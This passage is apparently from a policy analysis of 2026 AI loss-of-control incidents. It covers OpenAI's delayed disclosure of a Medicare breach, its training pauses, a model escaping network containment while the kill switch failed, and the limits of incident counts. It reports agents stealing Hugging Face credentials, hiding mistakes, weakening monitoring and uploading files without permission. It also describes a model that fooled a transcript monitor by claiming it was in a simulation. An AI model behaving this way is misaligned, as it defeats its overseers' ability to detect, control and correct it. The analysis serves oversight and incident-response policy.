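OpenAI was much slower to report the Medicare breach. It recorded the incident on 12 August, then waited 29 days before emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email, three months after the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government's nine-day delay was shorter, but it would also be too long if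 an agent were still active.

On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary procedure for disclosing incidents. Any employee can flag a case, and anyone who is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI will publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve third parties will generally take longer.

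Another Medicare breach would probably fall into that slowest group, even though incidents in that group need someone outside the company to act. OpenAI can issue a notice before it finishes investigating, but a fixed deadline for telling the victim, separate from the one for telling the public, would be better.

The law does little to fill this gap. California's duty to report a loss of control applies only if someone dies or is injured, although the state separately covers some models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring. An OpenAI researcher told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards.

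### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's governance framework from May covered loss of control. But in June the company's on-call staff let the compromised run continue, so the framework evidently didn't give them a clear reason to stop it.

OpenAI did pause reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on the latest models it intended to release, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. Besides the break-in, the company had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* had reported in July that safety experts drew a similar conclusion from the attack itself. The incident therefore did lead to action under a tier, but it was the cybersecurity tier. An agent that evaded its operators without hacking skill might not have triggered it.

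The general halt ended after two weeks, but the largest planned training run stayed on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to upgraded environments. Restarting each job only when its own containment is ready is a sensible way to end a pause.

OpenAI also adopted a rule for future alerts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. This rule would probably have stopped the compromised run on 27 June, since that alert was real, but fast agents can still do a lot in the hour it allows.

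The September pause followed a much smaller incident. On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI later said that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models that day and resumed on 1 October. In June the company had let a run continue after a more serious warning, so its threshold for stopping had come down.

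TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch also failed. If so, this brief escape came closer to the usual meaning of loss of control than the attack on Hugging Face did, because staff had partly lost the ability to shut a model down.

Three days before the September pause ended, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety documentation, which also cover how to investigate misalignment incidents. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that, three weeks after the pause ended, the company said frontier models would no longer have internet access in training. These changes are substantial, but OpenAI decided both what triggered the pause and when to end it, so outsiders have to trust its judgement that the problem was fixed. A company could make this easier to check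 by announcing its restart conditions when it pauses, such as a successful shutdown drill and a week in which testers fail to escape containment.

### Warning signs and emergency plans

Intelligence agencies try to notice threats early by listing in advance the signs they would expect to see. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this method to loss of control. An "indicator" is a sign that could in theory precede loss of control, such as an AI system acquiring resources without permission. An "indication" is documented evidence of such a sign, such as agents collecting other people's Hugging Face credentials. Analysts use the indications to choose a level on the 0-to-5 warning scale.

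The Hugging Face attack is difficult to place on this scale. It began in an evaluation, which suggests level 1, the level for signs seen only in research. But the description of level 4 includes strategic concealment, measurable harm, and three or more indicators in one case, and all of these were arguably present. The scale is based on the assumption that research is a safer setting than real use, which the events of 2026 undermine. It would work better if the level depended on whether an agent had affected systems outside the test.

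AI companies moved quickly to lock down their agents after the summer's breakouts, but the delays of 11 days, 54 days and about seven months support Verma's December argument that detection has lagged behind. An experiment in Anthropic's assessment also supports this argument. It found that a new type of monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation.

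Monitoring and response seem to be improving. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, and OpenAI acted on the September escape the same day. But Anthropic built or tested these monitors with the known incidents in mind, so they may do worse on the next incident.

Emergency planning also has to cover what happens after detection. Somani and colleagues' 2025 report for RAND divides the response to a loss of control into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Escalation, getting the information to someone with the authority to act, was arguably the weakest part in 2026. At OpenAI, a team had noticed the message board in late May, but the people in charge of the July response didn't understand its importance. In Australia, the warning went to a public inbox.

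Both failures are easy to fix. A company can let on-call staff stop any run without asking permission, and require a senior person's approval to continue after a serious alert. A government can publish a contact who answers at night. Containing an AI outside the company is harder, because hosting companies and foreign authorities must agree in advance to shut down copies of it that they may know nothing about.

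### What incident counts cannot show

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Anthropic's assessment covers four. These counts don't measure how dangerous the companies' models are relative to each other, because OpenAI's list includes agents that uploaded files without asking or hid mistakes, while Anthropic's covers only break-ins. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that does neither.

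Counting incidents by publication date is also misleading. OpenAI's disclosures were concentrated in September and October because it was reviewing old records, so a chart of them would show a surge in misbehaviour months after much of it took place.

Converting the counts into rates doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from situations where a break-in was much less likely.

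These rates also don't apply directly to the public's use of AI. The models in the hacking exercises had instructions to attack something and lacked their usual safeguards. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. But the Medicare agent was doing ordinary research, and the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring were doing ordinary coding, so unusual tests can't explain every incident.

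The number of serious incidents could also fall because agents get better at hiding them. One of METR's investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack might be the last warning shot "we get". An incident count would therefore be more informative if the company also published the share of planted violations that its monitors catch.
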